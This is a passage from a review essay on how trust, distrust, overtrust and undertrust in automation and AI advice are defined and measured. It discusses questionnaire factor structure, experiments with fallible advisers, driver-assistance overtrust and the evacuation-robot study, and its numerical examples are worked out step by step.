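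Even a weak tendency to agree with items regardless of their content could account for the whole departure from perfect opposition in the video experiment. Let *T* be a person's trust and *A* an unrelated tendency to agree. The trust items then measure *T* + *A*, and the distrust items measure −*T* + *A*. The correlation between the two sets is −(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the variance of *A* divided by the variance of *T*. Without any tendency to agree, the correlation is −1. It reaches the experiment's corrected value of −0.77 when *a* = 0.13, which means the variance of the tendency to agree is only about an eighth of the variance of trust.

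Item wording may have produced the separate trust and distrust factors, though this isn't proven. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the possibility and point out that wording has distorted the factor structure of questionnaires about usability and website aesthetics. They argue that there are independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that theory has to decide such questions. This is a fair reason for keeping two scores, but then the factor analyses can't also count as strong evidence for the theory.

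To separate the explanations, researchers could add an item such as "I am not confident in the system", which is worded negatively but is about trust. If answers to it group with answers to the other trust items, the content of the items matters more than whether they are worded positively or negatively. Researchers could also shuffle the items, because the original order always puts the distrust statements first, and position could affect the answers.

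Evidence from outside the scale is suggestive but limited. Peters and Visser cite a study of online advice sites in which people's general disposition to distrust was a better predictor of how risky they found the sites than their disposition to trust. They also report that Vaske, who reviewed the debate in organisational psychology, thinks work treating trust and distrust as two dimensions has mostly repeated common-sense assumptions without testing them.

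### The case for healthy distrust

Peters and Visser have a practical reason for treating distrust as a separate concept. They worry about disuse, when people ignore correct advice, and about overtrust, which they define as relying on an AI system when it is wrong. Raising trust reduces disuse, but lowering it reduces overtrust only by reducing all reliance, including reliance on correct advice.

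Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and a user who can't tell which are right follows 80 per cent of them. She follows 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones. If a warning lowers her trust so that she follows only 60 per cent, those numbers fall to 54 and 6, so she avoids two errors but loses 18 good recommendations. She needs a way to reject the wrong ones in particular, which Peters and Visser call "the ability to identify reasons not to rely". They argue that trust as Mayer and colleagues define it does not include this ability, because that definition applies whether or not the person can monitor the other party. They argue that distrust does include it, since distrust involves wariness and monitoring.

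They are right that less trust is not enough, but the ability to identify errors is a skill, and wariness is at most a motive for using it. A radiologist may spot a misread scan without suspecting the software, while a suspicious layperson will not spot it. Psychological experiments on distrust have had mixed results. Distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. But the psychologist Ruth Mayo, whom Paaßen and colleagues discuss, calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword", because it also makes people more likely to disbelieve what is true. She recommends pausing to judge accuracy before accepting or rejecting a claim, and notes that this too helps only people who know something about the subject.

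Paaßen and colleagues give distrust a different object. They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards the way someone uses an AI system in a particular social setting. In their example, a health insurer sets premiums using a system that estimates a person's risk of illness, and independent agencies have certified the system in every respect. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer gains from overestimating her risk. She may also think that no machine should make such a decision. Neither reason depends on an error in the scores, so greater accuracy would not remove her distrust.

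Calling distrust "healthy" expresses approval, so the term needs a standard. Paaßen and colleagues suggest judging distrust by what the person relies on instead of the system, such as a doctor's own experience when it conflicts with an AI diagnosis. They admit that this makes healthy distrust a limited remedy, because many people lack the knowledge or experience, and others have to follow a system they distrust because of workplace rules or because they need welfare payments. They also take seriously the objection that distrust could delay useful systems, and ask how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over it. They answer that cases of discrimination and surveillance justify the delay for many present uses. That may well be true of the insurer, but it would have to be argued for each use, and healthy distrust as a concept is little help in deciding when the delay should end.

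### An experiment with fallible advice

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether encouraging distrust protects people from an AI system's mistakes. They ran four small experiments with 131 participants in all, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated.

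Participants first sorted 216 images alone. In a later session they sorted 216 images with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the accuracy of this advice in advance. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time in the first three blocks of 24 images, about 75, 60 and 45 per cent in the next three, and 90 per cent again in the last three. The three best performers received a bonus (40 euros in the laboratory).

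Before the advice began, half the participants read that the system was very good, that it could make some errors and that they should use it. The rest read the same information in a different order, with a warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system. They also read that human intuition is a useful guide to the system's errors.

The researchers measured performance by *d*′, a statistic from signal detection theory for how well a person can tell two categories apart, separate from any bias towards one answer. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and an unbiased person who gets 84 per cent right scores about 2. Average *d*′ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. It was about 2.0 in the first three blocks, fell to 1.3 or 1.4 when the advice got worse,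 and returned to about 2.0 at the end.

The warning did not help. Participants who read it improved by 0.85 over their unaided performance, and the others improved by 0.89. When the advice was right, the warned group gained slightly less from it, and the difference was statistically credible. When the advice was wrong, it may have harmed the warned group's performance slightly less, but that difference could easily have been zero. The warned group accepted 44 per cent of wrong advice, and the other group accepted 46 per cent. The benefit the researchers expected appeared only in the laboratory version with shapes.

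General caution could do little to help in the good blocks. A *d*′ of 2.0 corresponds to roughly 84 per cent correct, while the advice was right about 90 per cent of the time, so most participants would have done better there by following every suggestion. Distrust gives a person a reason to check advice, but these participants could check it only against their own eyes, which had given them a *d*′ of 0.95.

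The warning also probably produced little distrust. Participants rated their distrust five times on a seven-point scale. The warned group's ratings were about 0.16 points higher, but the 95 per cent interval included zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about distrust itself. It is good evidence that one cautious paragraph at the start does little, which matters for chatbot disclaimers. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance.

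The ratings do not settle whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two either. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but according to the results and discussion, trust fell and distrust rose. Trust and distrust, measured with one question each, had a strong negative correlation, but participants may have given the second answer as the opposite of the first. Peters and Scharlau conclude that their data neither support nor contradict the two-dimensional account.

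### Refusing a system and checking it closely

Defining distrust by behaviour avoids the problem of wording, but researchers must then choose which behaviour counts. In the two-dimensional scheme, as Scharowski and colleagues apply it to chatbots, a user with low trust and high distrust may avoid the chatbot or double-check its answers. A user with high trust and high distrust also double-checks. Double-checking can therefore occur with high or low trust, and a distrustful user may not check answers because they avoid the chatbot.

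Peters and Visser describe a study of online banking by Benamati and colleagues that had this difficulty. The study used customers' intention to use the service as the outcome of both trust and distrust, but Benamati and colleagues later suggested that the amount of monitoring might be a better outcome for distrust. With that change, a customer who closed her account and one who reads every statement would no longer be measured on the same scale.

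The dairy needs two measures for the same reason: the share of batches an operator hands over to the controller, and the share of those batches the operator checks. An operator who runs all 100 of his batches by hand has a use rate of zero, and his monitoring rate is undefined because he has handed over no batches to check. His colleague leaves all 100 on automatic and checks 60. If a researcher counts only checks, the first operator appears to trust the controller more, even though he never uses it.

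Suppose an engineer then repairs the controller, and the man who refused to use it switches to automatic but checks every batch for a week. His distrust has ended if distrust means refusing to use the controller, but it has just begun if distrust means checking it closely.

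## What do overtrust and undertrust compare trust with?

To judge whether someone overtrusts or undertrusts a system, we need to know how much they trust it and how much trust it deserves, both in the same unit. For example, if an operator still checks every batch a week after the controller was repaired, a colleague would need both amounts to know whether he undertrusts it. Researchers who write about overtrust and undertrust often leave out part of this information.

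### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In 1987 Muir presented a model of how people could match their trust in decision aids to what the aids can do. This match is usually called calibration. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, and the area below it is what Lee and See call "distrust" and many others call undertrust.

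A person can land on the diagonal by luck. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an operator supervises several controllers that work between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, but the success rates she expects of them only range from 75 to 85 per cent:

trust = 0.80 + 0.25 × (reliability − 0.80)

Her trust is calibrated for the middle controller, which works 80 per cent of the time, but she overtrusts the worst by 15 percentage points and undertrusts the best by 15. A researcher who tested her only on the middle controller would miss both errors.

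Specificity is how closely trust attaches to one part of a system or one moment. Suppose the dairy's controller holds the temperature properly 99 per cent of the time but completes its cleaning cycle only 81 per cent. An operator with low functional specificity might trust the whole machine at 90 per cent, its average, and so undertrust the heating and overtrust the cleaning by 9 percentage points each. Muir and Moray observed an example of low functional specificity, in which distrust spread from a bad pump display to a good pump control.

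Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, for example when a sensor gets dirty. Lee and See consider this desirable, but a change in results does not always mean a change in capability. A controller that works 99 per cent of the time will occasionally fail without having become any worse, so an operator who loses trust in it after each failure is reacting to chance.

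### Subtracting a reliability from a rating

Lee and See's graph works only if both axes use the same unit. Most questionnaires measure trust on a scale such as 1 to 7, while engineers state reliability as a percentage, and a rating alone doesn't show how to convert it. For example, a user might rate her trust at 5 in a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. Her rating becomes 71 per cent if 5 is divided by 7, or 67 per cent if 1 counts as zero and 7 as complete trust. By either rule, she undertrusts the system by about 20 points. But she may give a 5 to anything she would happily depend on at work and keep 7 for her closest friends. In that case, she might expect the system to be right 95 per cent of the time, which is overtrust.

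Mehrotra and colleagues found several studies that compared trust ratings with a system's fixed reliability, and concluded that the two are difficult to match. More often, researchers vary the reliability and check whether the ratings change with it. One study gave participants systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Another used a system whose reliability dropped from 100 per cent to 67, then 50, then zero. This approach avoids converting the ratings, but it tests resolution and not calibration. As Mehrotra and colleagues point out, if someone has little trust in a nearly perfect system and slightly more in a perfect one, their trust has changed in the right direction but is still too low.

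Another solution, used by some researchers, is to subtract the ideal number of tasks to hand over to the AI from the number a participant hands over. If the ideal is 14 tasks out of 20 and she hands over 17, her surplus is 3. This number is easy to interpret, but it measures reliance rather than trust, and the ideal depends on how the experimenter weighs speed against accuracy. Comparing the participant's forecast of the system's success rate with the actual rate would measure trust, at least for those who define trust as an expectation.

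### Four standards for one scan

Even when researchers agree on the units for measuring trust, they compare it with different things. Suppose a radiologist can accept or reject a diagnostic aid's readings. Her patient moved during the scan, so the image is blurred. The aid finds no tumour. She is 85 per cent sure that this reading is correct, and accepts it. Later tests find a tumour.

| Standard of comparison | Facts of the case | Verdict |
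|---|---|---|
| The aid's average reliability | Right on 90 per cent of all scans | Slight undertrust |
| Its reliability in the present situation | Right on 60 per cent of blurred scans | Overtrust |
| The user's own performance | She is right on 55 per cent of blurred scans | Accepting was the better choice |
| The outcome | The reading was wrong | Overtrust |

Researchers use all four. Average reliability is the simplest to measure, and several of the definitions that Mehrotra and colleagues collected use it. It suits a user who cannot tell easy cases from hard ones. This radiologist could see that the image was blurred, so the average is too lenient a standard for her.

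*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a perspective article on driving automation, instead calls for drivers to match their position to the system's actual reliability "in the current situation". It is hard to decide what counts as a situation. A researcher could narrow it from blurred scans to blurred scans of small tumours, and finally to a single scan, on which the aid is either right or wrong. Trust would then be compared with the outcome on that scan rather than with the aid's reliability. To stop before that point, the researcher has to decide which differences the user could have noticed.

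Mehrotra and colleagues quote a definition from research on human–robot teams that uses the user's own performance as the comparison. Under this definition, trust is appropriate when people give the robot the tasks it does better or more safely than they do and keep the rest. Only the choice matters, not the belief behind it, so the radiologist's trust counts as appropriate even though she greatly overestimated the aid. The definition also allows only two options, her reading and the aid's, when she could have ordered another scan.

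One paper in the review turns the outcome standard into a formula. It defines appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones, which its authors note is effectively the accuracy of the final decisions. Suppose a user knows that an aid is right on 90 scans in 100 but can't tell which ones. She does best to follow it every time. Under the formula, 90 of her decisions count as appropriate trust and ten as overtrust, although she is exactly right about how often the aid is correct. She could avoid those ten errors only by learning to recognise the scans the aid gets wrong.

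### Overtrust and its neighbours

*Trust in automated vehicles* describes a continuum from reluctance to use reliable automation, labelled "distrust or undertrust", to misuse, labelled "mistrust or overtrust". Both ends describe how people use automation, although the article elsewhere defines trust in automated driving as a person's subjective evaluation of how safely the vehicle can drive.

The continuum measures the gap between a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness, so a driver who greatly trusts an excellent car and one who has no trust in a terrible car both belong in the middle. The second driver distrusts the car in Lewicki and colleagues' sense, because he confidently expects it to do harm, but he does not undertrust it. The term "mistrust" adds to the confusion because it means overtrust on this continuum but distrust in Peters and Visser's work. A single position on the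 continuum also can't describe a driver who overtrusts the car's braking and undertrusts its steering.

The article also notes that authors describe overtrust as "complacency". Mehrotra and colleagues report that early researchers who saw people accept clearly incorrect advice called this either "automation bias" or "automation-induced complacency". The terms are more useful if each one names something different:

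- Overtrust is a state of the person, who trusts the system more than it warrants.
- Overreliance is an act, such as leaving the system to do a task that she should have done herself.
- Misuse is also an act, close to overreliance, although Lee and See use the word for the failures that result.
- Complacency is a lack of vigilance, which appears in how little she checks. Whether she checks too little depends on how much checking is best.
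- Automation bias is a recurring error of judgement, in which she accepts the system's advice although she has evidence that it is wrong.

Overtrust and overreliance can occur separately. An exhausted driver may hand control to an assistance system he knows is poor, which is overreliance without overtrust. If an operator thinks her controller is perfect but runs the heater by hand because she enjoys it, she overtrusts the controller without relying on it.

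Even "complacency" seems to have more than one meaning. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent, then had them monitor automation of constant reliability. People with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of the failures and those with low scores only 18.7 per cent, so the questionnaire did not identify the people who missed failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system.

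### Attempts to state the conditions

Work on driver assistance in Japan has produced the most explicit definitions. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, defines overtrust as a wrong diagnosis, in which the driver concludes that a system is trustworthy when it isn't. Overreliance is a wrong choice of action, in which the driver relies on the system because of overtrust.

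Inagaki and Itoh (2013) describe overtrust and overreliance with three axes each. The axes for overtrust are the dimension of trust that the driver overrates, the target object, and the driver's chances to observe the system. A driver may overrate performance ("it has coped with everything so far"), process ("I don't need to know how it works") or purpose ("it must have a reason for doing that"). The axes for overreliance are the type of action selected, the benefits the driver expects, and the time the driver has to intervene.

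Inagaki illustrates the axes with two systems. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers see it work every day, which makes it easy to trust too much, and relying on it lets them relax or study the route. An emergency braking system acts only for a few seconds before a likely crash. Drivers rarely see it work, and Inagaki argues that they would not rely on it excessively because they could not use those few seconds for anything else.

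A driver who believes that the car will brake in an emergency can benefit throughout the journey by following more closely or reading messages. Japanese regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention, which is one reason manufacturers designed the braking system to reduce crash damage rather than avoid crashes. The axes help identify where overtrust is likely, but they do not specify how reliable a system must be to count as trustworthy. Without that threshold, nobody can say whether a particular driver's diagnosis is wrong.

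Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, supplies a measure by stating both trust and trustworthiness as probabilities. Trustworthiness is the chance that the system works in each situation it was designed for, weighted by how often that situation occurs. Suppose a cruise control can brake at up to 0.25 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. It always works when light or moderate braking is enough, which covers 50 and 30 per cent of situations, and it works nine times in ten in the remaining 20 per cent, when hard braking is necessary:

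trustworthiness = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

A driver thinks that the system can brake at up to about 0.2 g. He divides the situations within that limit into two kinds, which he expects 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and is certain that it will work in both:

trust = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0

The driver's trust is higher than the system's trustworthiness, but Itoh does not consider this overtrust, because the driver expects less of the system than it can do. This holds only if the system's failures happen when it has to brake harder than 0.2 g. Both totals are probabilities, but subtracting one from the other is misleading because they average over different situations.

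Itoh sets three conditions, any of which is enough for overtrust. The driver may overestimate the system's chance of success in a situation it was designed for. They may expect it to work in situations outside its design, such as those that require braking beyond its limit. Or they may misunderstand its function, for instance by expecting cruise control that ignores stationary objects to stop for a traffic jam.

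Itoh tested for overtrust with twelve drivers in a simulator over four days. The drivers knew that the cruise control had a braking limit but not what it was, and nobody told them how it would respond to stopped vehicles. In 84 trials the vehicle ahead braked at 0.35 g, too hard for the system to match, and three drivers crashed once each. In another test, after 20 minutes of driving, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary queue, and one of the twelve drivers crashed. Video showed that the four who crashed were neither drowsy nor distracted and were looking at the road.

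On this evidence they were not complacent, if complacency means a lack of vigilance. Itoh attributes the crashes to wrong ideas about the system. Such ideas would be overtrust by his conditions, because nothing malfunctioned and the system's limits were fixed. But a driver can look at the road without thinking about it, or misjudge how hard the vehicle ahead is braking. Itoh also analysed how late the drivers braked from the first day to the last, which gives some evidence of their attitude before they crashed.

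Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, build on Inagaki's definition and reduce it to two conditions, that the driver trusts the automation and that the automation cannot handle the driving task. They combine trust with the driver's mental model of the vehicle and with risk homeostasis, the theory that people behave more riskily when they perceive less risk than they are willing to accept. A driver who wrongly trusts the automation with a task may therefore underestimate the danger and take more risks.

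Under these two conditions, overtrust can begin or end without any change in the driver. Someone who trusts lane-keeping assistance isn't overtrusting it while the lane markings are clear, but is once they fade. Liu and Hiraoka acknowledge that neither the driver nor the system can observe overtrust directly, because the driver doesn't fully know the system's limits and the system can't measure the driver's trust. Drivers usually recognise it only afterwards.

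### The robot and the fire alarm

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports an experiment in which people seemed to trust a robot unreasonably. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, steered it into the wrong room and around in two circles before it reached the conference room. The hallway then filled with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers could leave by a marked exit or follow the robot's directions to an exit at the back.

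All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started, but two never left the room and two others were left out of the analysis. Robinette told R&D World that across all versions of the experiment, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the smaller follow-up studies followed it. In one of those studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

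Whether this behaviour was overtrust depends on the standard. Half of the 26 had only seen the robot guide them well, so their experience supported following it. By the outcome standard, the other 13 didn't overtrust the robot either, since it pointed to an exit in the main experiment. The case for overtrust depends on those 13, who had seen the robot make mistakes, and on the assumption that a robot that struggles to find a conference room will also struggle to find a way out. The sign on its side gave them some reason to think it was best at evacuation. The dark room is a much stronger case of overtrust, because people there could see that the robot's advice was poor when they received it.

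Thirteen people are also too few to show that earlier errors make no difference. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it make an error, there would still be about a 5.5 per cent chance that all 13 would follow it (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055).

Several other explanations fit the same behaviour. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. They also considered that young students might trust technology more. The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports another suggestion, that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. If people felt no danger, the situation lacked the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition requires. If they were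 being polite or obedient, they were cooperating, and could have done so without expecting the robot to be right.

Some of the results count against the simplest of these alternatives, that participants were merely being polite or wanted to finish the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor quotes the researchers as finding that only errors the robot made during the emergency could persuade people not to follow it. Participants with those motives should have followed it regardless. At least some people were therefore judging the robot, and they gave more weight to what it was doing at the time than to what it had done before.

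Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, object to how Robinette's team linked the behaviour to trust. The team asked participants afterwards whether their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it, which may have encouraged them to agree and hidden other reasons. Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of unfamiliar robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply, and why. During a fire alarm, 93 per cent said they would follow a robot with a partly human shape and 79 per cent a box on wheels. When the same robots asked for an identity document, only 25 and 38 per cent respectively said they would hand it over.

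People explained their answers by the robot's professional look, its voice and how it moved, as well as the situation and things they had seen in the media. Some mentioned trust. What people say they would do after watching a video is weaker evidence than whether they walk through smoke, but the study shows that an alarm and an instruction can be enough for most people to say they would follow a robot with no record. That makes it less surprising that a bad record had so little effect in Robinette's experiment.

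### Reading overtrust back from the failure

Real accidents usually provide less evidence for judging trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* says that a slow or inadequate response to an automation failure "can often be interpreted as an excess of trust". Lee and See make a similar interpretation at the start of their review, where they describe pilots who failed to intervene because they trusted the autopilot.

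This reasoning is circular when the failure is the only evidence of overtrust. An investigator might say that the pilots did not intervene because they overtrusted the autopilot, and then cite their failure to intervene as evidence that they overtrusted it. In that case, "overtrust" only redescribes the failure. No finding could prove him wrong, because pilots who failed to intervene through confusion or fatigue would have left the same evidence.

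Liu and Hiraoka infer that a driver overtrusted his car's automation in a fatal crash in the United States in 2016, when the system did not detect a white truck crossing the highway in strong sunlight. He had held the steering wheel for only 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the crash. This is evidence, independent of the crash, that he relied heavily on the system, but it doesn't show what he believed. Liu and Hiraoka also say that he may have been overconfident in his own ability to take over in time, which would be a mistake about himself rather than the car.

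Even if overtrust causes some accidents, it may not have caused a particular one. Suppose that 500 drivers overtrust their cars and 2 per cent of them crash, while another 500 have accurate beliefs about their cars and 1 per cent of them crash. Ten of the 15 crashes will involve overtrusting drivers, but those drivers would have had about five crashes anyway, so overtrust accounts for only about five of the 15. An investigator who blames overtrust for every crash will be wrong about two-thirds of the time. An investigator who studies only crashes will also miss the 490 drivers who overtrusted their cars and did not crash.

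To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need evidence of what the person expected that does not come from the failure. They could ask drivers beforehand what the car will do when it reaches a stationary queue, then compare the crashes of those who answer correctly with those of drivers who don't. Liu and Hiraoka suggest using a camera to check whether a driver's foot is ready to brake as the vehicle ahead slows down. This would work before any accident, but it measures readiness rather than trust, and a driver may be unready because they are tired, even if they don't trust the car.

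Undertrust raises the same problem. Mehrotra and colleagues say that operators contributed to several accidents, including a train accident in Baltimore, by trusting their control systems too little. An operator who doesn't act on a correct warning may have undertrusted the equipment, but he may also have misunderstood the warning or never noticed it.

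## Do people's trust ratings match what they do?

Trust ratings taken before a failure help predict accidents only if people who report more trust also act differently. Early experiments in simulated industrial plants found a strong link between ratings and behaviour. Later research has mostly found a weak link, especially when comparing different people.

### Taking over a simulated plant

In experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996, participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in its automatic equipment. They left equipment on automatic when they trusted it and preferred to control it by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Even small errors that did not affect the plant's output could lower trust considerably, but as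 errors grew larger, each further increase lowered trust by less.

Part of this link may come from the quality of the equipment. When a pump works badly, an operator has reason to lower her trust rating and, because she is losing milk, to take over. Her rating and her actions would then change together even if trust didn't influence her actions.

The instructions can strengthen the link further. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a similar plant, in which a pump failed in one trial on one day and in every trial on another. Participants used a ten-point scale, and the instructions told them to "assess the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this wording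 may have led people to base their trust ratings on performance.

In Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment, participants again ran a pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in the automatic controllers, but this time they also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand. They could earn bonuses for good performance, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of methods. They generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true.

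Suppose two dairy operators both rate their trust in the controller at 7 out of 10, but one rates her own skill at 5 and the other at 9. Lee and Moray modelled such choices with logit functions, which turn a difference between ratings into a probability. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing automatic control is

1 / (1 + e^−(trust − self-confidence))

This gives 88 per cent for the first operator and 12 per cent for the second, although both would score the same on a trust questionnaire. Lee and Moray's full model also needed a term for each person's bias towards manual or automatic control, so two people with the same pair of ratings could behave differently.

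Self-confidence does not always matter this much. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports an experiment with an alarm system that showed a green cue for "let pass". People who reported more trust after training later relied more on the green cues (a correlation of 0.31), but they were no more likely to comply with alarms. Their confidence in their own decisions predicted neither reliance on the green cues nor compliance with alarms. The result may differ from the plant's because the plant operator had to choose between the controller and running the heater by hand, and so had to compare the controller with herself, whereas someone using an alarm system can consider each cue and still make the decision.

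### Comparing one person with another

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence, their term for reliance in the broad sense. Across people, the average correlation between the two was "quite low". Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, later described this result as no significant correlation. Knowing which of two people trusts a system more is therefore little help in predicting which of them will depend on it more.

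The review also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as much as it raised dependence. If an upgrade raised average trust by 0.8 standard deviations, an engineer should expect dependence to rise by about 0.4 standard deviations. An engineer who judged the upgrade by trust surveys alone would overestimate how much users' behaviour had changed.

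Individual experiments can show a stronger link. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions using an aid called Caskade, which gave correct advice in 28 of the 32 situations that required a turn. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in compliance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the student who trusted Caskade more also complied more in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if trust and compliance were unrelated.

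Even that estimate is less certain than it looks. The paper reports a correlation of 0.36 between trust and the final score as not significant, but with 72 people it would be clearly significant. The reported significance levels would fit a sample of 20 to 30, so either the results contain a mistake or the correlations cover only some of the students. With 25 people, the 95 per cent interval around 0.45 would run from about 0.07, a negligible link, to 0.72, a strong one.

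Trust ratings can be closely linked to behaviour within each person even when the correlation across people is weak. Suppose one operator rates a controller at 4 when it works well and 2 when it drifts, while her colleague rates it at 9 and 7. Both check it every ten minutes when it works well and every five when it drifts. In either condition, their ratings differ by five points but they check equally often. Each, however, checks twice as often when their own rating drops by two points. People may use the same scale differently, so a drop in one person's rating can be more informative about behaviour than the gap between two people's ratings.

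Random error weakens the correlation between trust ratings and behaviour, as it did the one between trust and distrust scores. People answer a single question about trust somewhat differently each time, and a few dozen decisions give only a rough estimate of how someone usually behaves. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.6, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, would appear as only 0.39. Some of the gap between ratings and behaviour is therefore probably noise, but noise cannot explain results in which different factors affect ratings and behaviour.

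### Trust just before a decision

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether a person's current trust in an AI assistant affects their next decision. Participants each worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw a simulated assistant's advice and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. In two versions of the experiment, 30 people answered science questions, and in a third, 20 doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms.

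The analysis covered only cases in which the participant had initially disagreed with the assistant, because people who already agreed with it almost always kept their answer. Doctors over-relied on the assistant more when their trust was high, accepting 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. They under-relied on it more when their trust was low, rejecting 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Both terms here depend on whether the assistant's diagnosis was correct in each case.

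Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and how often people switched to the assistant's answer. They grouped the decisions by trust level, calculated the share of switches at each level and then correlated the trust levels with those shares. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so these figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.45 for Caskade.

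If the chance of switching rises steadily from 30 per cent at a trust rating of 0 to 60 per cent at a rating of 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each level, the average switching rate at each level has a correlation of 1 with trust. The correlation across individual decisions is only about 0.19. A researcher could predict fairly well how the switching rate in 1,000 decisions at high trust would differ from the rate in 1,000 at low trust, but would do little better than chance at predicting a single decision.

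The grouping also combines decisions from different people. Someone whose trust is always low contributes many decisions to the low end, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between people rather than changes within each person. A doctor who knows the field well might rate the assistant low and rightly prefer her own answers. But expertise would not explain why doctors with low trust rejected so many correct diagnoses, since it should help them recognise those.

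### When one changes and the other does not

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gradually changed an aid's reliability and tracked both people's trust ratings and their behaviour. The 80 people in the analysis judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. After they answered, the aid gave its recommendation and they could change their answer. For half, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over six blocks of 50 images, and for the other half it fell from 100 to 50. Participants rated their trust 31 times.

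Average trust stayed flat in both groups. Dependence, the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer, tended to rise by about 2 percentage points per block in the group where reliability rose, and to fall by about 3 in the group where it fell. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust.

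Another explanation is that people do not change how they use the aid. Suppose they get 75 per cent of the images right unaided. When the aid disagrees, they switch on 60 per cent of the images they got wrong and 40 per cent of those they got right, because they feel less sure when they are wrong. With a perfect aid, every disagreement is over an image they got wrong, so they switch 60 per cent of the time. With an aid that is right half the time, three quarters of the disagreements are over images they got right, so the switching rate falls to 45 per cent. Dependence would change by 15 points even though nobody had noticed any change in the aid. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance, which would also have made it hard to judge the aid's.

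Research on automated driving has found the reverse. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants predicted whether an automated car would handle various driving situations, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the system's decisions. Some participants began in an overtrust condition and others in an undertrust condition. Reported trust varied with the system's accuracy, but agreement depended on the initial condition and was higher after overtrust at every level of accuracy.

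Whether ratings or behaviour respond faster to a change in reliability therefore seems to depend on the task. Trust ratings alone can't establish whether behaviour has changed.

### Where drivers look

None of these advice experiments measures whether people check the advice, since a person can accept a recommendation with or without verifying it. Automated driving allows a more direct comparison, because eye trackers can record how often a driver looks at the road or the instruments. In conditional automation, the car steers, controls its speed and monitors its surroundings. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers who trust such a system will probably keep it switched on and monitor the driving less.

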